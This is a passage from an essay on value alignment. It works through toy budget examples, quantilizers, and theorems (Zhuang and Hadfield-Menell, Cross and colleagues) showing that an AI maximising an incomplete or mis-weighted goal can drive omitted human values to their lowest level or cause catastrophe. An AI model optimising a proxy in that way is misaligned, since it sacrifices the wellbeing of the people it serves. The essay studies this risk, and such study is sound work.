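Searching less hard can help. Cross and colleagues recommend considering "quantilizers", agents that choose from a top share of their options instead of always taking the best. If Ben chose at random from his top 1 per cent, he would pick the option with the meaningless bonus once in 10,000 times. Ann could then expect a score of about 2.7 instead of 0.

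*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a related result about artificial agents that maximise an imperfect measure of what people want. A sufficiently capable agent will bring about a catastrophe unless people put an astronomical amount of information into the measure. An agent with sufficiently limited abilities can still improve on the present by maximising a suitable measure that contains much less information.

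### One budget and different wants

Different wants can also conflict because they draw on the same resources. Suppose Ann and Ben both value a shared good s, such as clean rivers. Ann also values a private good a, and Ben values a private good b. Ann controls the whole budget of 100 coins, and each coin buys one unit of any good.

Suppose first that Ann's utility is s + 1.1a and Ben's is s + 1.1b. A coin spent on a always gives Ann slightly more utility than a coin spent on the rivers (s), so she spends everything on a. Ben's utility is then 0, even though Ann cares about the rivers almost as much as she cares about a.

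Now suppose that each good brings diminishing returns, so that Ann's utility is √s + √a and Ben's is √s + √b. Ann does best by splitting the budget evenly between s and a, which gives her √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Spending everything on a would give her only 10. Ben gets √50, or about 7.1, which is half of the 14.1 he would get if he controlled the budget.

We can also vary how much both of them care about their private goods compared with the rivers. The table gives Ben's utility as a percentage of the most he could have had:

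| Weight on private good | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 55% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 45% |

With constant returns, Ann spends the whole budget on whichever good brings slightly more per coin, so a small change in the weight takes Ben from everything he could want to nothing. With diminishing returns, she gains more from a mixture, so the same change hardly affects him.

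How Ben fares therefore depends more on the shape of their values, including his own, than on the size of the overlap. If his utility is s × b, Ann's even split still leaves him with nothing, because she spends nothing on b. Variety and pleasure seem to combine in this way, so a future without variety loses most of its value however much pleasure it contains.

### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about what happens to Ben's private good. In their model, a human gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes of the world the human cares about. More of any attribute is always better for the human, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can always get a little more of one by giving up some of another.

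Under these assumptions, if the robot's changes to the world settle down, every attribute that its goal omits ends up at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the robot could exchange a little of it for more of something its goal includes, so it would keep making changes.

How bad this is depends on how low the attribute can go. In one example, the designers of a website's recommendations care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best they can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the robot maximises the sum of the first two, and no attribute can fall below 0, it will end with about 7.1 of each and 0 of the other two. The total is then about 14.1, which is a loss but not a catastrophe.

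Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete goal is certain to push the human's utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed for every such goal if and only if, for each utility level, the possible states at or above it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means an attribute can't keep getting worse while gains elsewhere make up for it. Health is probably like this, since no amount of advertising revenue would compensate people for starving.

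The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that attributes always compete. A clever bee who filled the countryside with clover for her hive might also please a human who liked to look at it. Her goals would leave out his enjoyment, but pursuing them wouldn't drive it to its lowest level. The theorem is therefore more alarming when satisfying different wants uses up the same land, energy or time than when the wants happen to go together.

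Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also examines when maximising a simplified substitute for what we value is harmful. Cross and colleagues report his objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that leave something out, when a goal could instead respond in a simplified way to everything people care about. Cross and colleagues therefore studied an agent that cares about all the same attributes as humans but trades them off at different rates. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to people who hate them.

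The agent's goals offer one protection, since it won't choose a state if it could improve one attribute without making another worse. But many states pass this test, and some may be terrible by human standards. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any such state, some agent with the same list of concerns would aim for it.

Listing terminal goals is a poor way to find the shared part. A human and a bee could have the same list and differ only in their priorities, and the human might still find the bee's ideal world hardly worth living in.

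### Wants that are soon satisfied

Ann left Ben with nothing partly because she always wanted more of her private good. Suppose that with constant returns she cared about only the first 10 units of it. She would spend 10 coins on a and the other 90 on the rivers, and Ben would get 90 out of a possible 110. If there were no shared good, she would have 90 coins left over and no reason either to keep them from Ben or to give them to him.

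Selfish wants might be satisfied in this way as the world gets richer, though Carlsmith considers this prediction convenient and still in need of evidence. A single unlimited want is also enough to make a mind use up all the remaining resources, even if its other wants are modest. A bee that was content with a small hive but also wanted to know as many digits of pi as possible would eventually want the human's meadow to compute more of them.

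Values that mainly oppose something are easier to satisfy because many different outcomes avoid it. A negative utilitarian who cares only about preventing suffering could accept a universe of bare rock or one full of paperclips. Fragility can also be one-sided. The negative utilitarian might have no complaint about a universe of pure bliss, but a classical utilitarian, who also values happiness, would regard an empty universe as a terrible waste.

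This makes relieving suffering a sturdier candidate for the shared part than most, since many possible worlds contain no suffering. But whether suffering is relieved depends on what else the agent in charge wants. If a bee cared slightly more about the order of the hive than about suffering, and each brought constant returns, she might treat suffering as Ann treated the rivers and do nothing to reduce it. She might even cause suffering if that helped the hive.

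### Concern for what others want

Ann could also care how well Ben does by his own standards. Suppose that in the case of constant returns she adds a fraction k of Ben's utility to her own. Her utility becomes

s + 1.1a + k(s + 1.1b) = (1 + k)s + 1.1a + 1.1kb.

Once k is greater than 0.1, meaning that she cares about Ben more than a tenth as much as about herself, a coin spent on the rivers brings her more than a coin spent on a. She then spends the whole budget on the rivers, and Ben's utility rises from 0 to 100 out of 110. A little concern can therefore make a large difference when there is something both people want.

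Ann's concern for Ben helps him less when they have nothing else in common. If the only goods are a, which Ann values, and b, which Ben values, and both bring constant returns, Ann will spend nothing on b unless she cares about Ben at least as much as about herself. She will spend something on b if returns diminish, for example if value grows with the square root of spending. In that case, if she cares about Ben a tenth as much as about herself (k = 0.1), she will spend about one coin in a hundred on b, which gives Ben about a tenth of the value he would get if she spent everything on it.

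Concern for what someone wants has the advantage of still applying when his values change. If Ben gives up his private good for another, Ann's goals already cover the new one. But she has to find out what he wants, including in situations he has never thought about, and Armstrong and Mindermann's work suggests that she can't learn this from his behaviour alone. She also has to care what he wants in the first place, and a species that cooperates only because it benefits from cooperating may not have that concern.

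### Divided power and trade

Carlsmith thinks the problem is partly about the balance of power. People have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly because checks and balances meant they did not have to find out what any one person would do with unlimited power.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 50 coins each and the returns are constant. Each cell gives Ann's utility and then Ben's:

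| | Ben pays for the rivers | Ben pays for b |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pays for the rivers | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| Ann pays for a | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the farmers' harvest, so without an agreement both pay for their private goods and each ends up with 55. That is much better for Ben than the 0 he got when Ann had all the money. If they can make a binding agreement to pay for the rivers, each gets 100, and neither has to change what they want for its own sake.

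Ben could bargain with far less than half the money. Ann gains 1 for each coin he moves from b to the rivers and loses only 0.1 for each coin she moves from a to the rivers, so she could agree to move up to ten coins for each of his. With 5 coins, he could get her to spend as many as 50 on the rivers. He would have nothing to offer her if he had no coins.

Agents can also trade without a shared good if they care about different things to different degrees. Suppose Ann values a northern field at 8 and a southern one at 2, while Ben values them the other way round. If each owns half of both fields, each has land they value at 5. If Ann takes the northern field and Ben the southern one, each has land they value at 8. But the saint and her exact opposite can't make such a trade, since whatever one gains the other loses.

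Being able to bargain can also leave someone worse off. If Ben hated a certain noise, Ann could buy a machine that made it and demand his coins in return for leaving it off.

Carlsmith warns that a balance of power doesn't by itself make a world good. If every powerful agent wanted some kind of office supply, they might trade peacefully and fill the universe with staples and thumb-tacks. He concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they needn't rule. One of his readers objected to the stronger claim that adding powerful agents with different values is always bad for us. Every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, but the reader doubted that he would be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

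The population growth example is reassuring about people, who gain a lot from one another's work and ideas. It is less reassuring about agents who could do everything for themselves, since Ben could bargain with Ann only because he had something she wanted.

### How narrow the target may be

The calculations so far compare one agent's ideal with another's. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) asks how many possible futures would be nearly as good as the best one by a *single* set of values. He calls an extremely good future "eutopia" and argues that it is a fragile target. He discusses moral catastrophes that are already happening and argues that it would be easy to commit more in the future.

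He also considers whether the value of a future might be the product of several factors. Suppose there are ten factors and a civilisation achieves 80 per cent of the best possible level on each. The future would be 80 per cent as good as it could be if we averaged the factors, but only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, as good if we multiplied them. If any factor were zero, perhaps because nobody is conscious, the product would be zero and the future would be worth nothing.

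MacAskill calls moral views "fussy" if they set such a narrow target, and examines views on which value can grow without limit as well as views on which it is bounded. Ann's budget suggests why limits could matter. If value grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, and the best use of a coin is ten times as good as the second best, then a civilisation that chooses the second-best use achieves only a tenth of what it could. If value has a ceiling that either use can reach, that choice makes no difference in the end. But a ceiling on the value of good things doesn't limit the harm from bad ones. A civilisation could have all the art and friendship anyone could want and still torture animals on a vast scale.

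Even if the target is narrow, missing it might not be terrible. A future 11 per cent as good as the best possible one could be a disaster compared with what was possible and still be far better than the present. Carlsmith similarly thinks that many people would make the future a pleasant place to live, even if none of them would make it ideal by anyone else's standards.

### Evidence from ordinary cases

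Nearly all observed moral agreement concerns ordinary cases. Anthropologists have recorded that people in many societies approve of returning favours, but those people had no opportunity to act on their values at the scale of a planet. Alexander imagines two people whose ideas of happiness differ so slightly that they agree about 99.9 per cent of questions and never notice the difference. We would expect this agreement in ordinary cases whether or not people's values diverged at the extremes, so it is little evidence for either possibility.

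Researchers can ask people about extreme cases directly. In the PhilPapers survey, most philosophers said they would not enter the experience machine, but some said they would. If contact with reality is one of the values that Yudkowsky thinks we must not lose, this minority already disagrees with the majority about something that could determine how good a whole future is. But the answers may not be stable. Someone who is repelled by every extreme, as Alexander is, may choose whichever option the wording makes sound less repellent.

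Mathematics can't settle the matter either, because the theorems only show what would happen under stated assumptions. To say how likely a harmful difference is, we would need a probability for each set of values an agent might have. Cross and colleagues consider giving simpler values a higher probability, but point out that changing the programming language used to measure simplicity can then make the probability of any particular set almost as high or low as one likes. For evolved minds, the obvious evidence would be the values of other species as intelligent and powerful as humans, but we know of none.

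Technology provides some evidence about humans. One of Alexander's readers argued that it has already presented people with cases beyond those on which older moralities agreed. The reader's example was factory farming, which hardly arose as a question a few centuries ago. People who all think cruelty to animals is wrong now disagree about whether to shut down an industry that kills billions of animals. They still live together, though none of them has had the power to impose an answer on everyone else.
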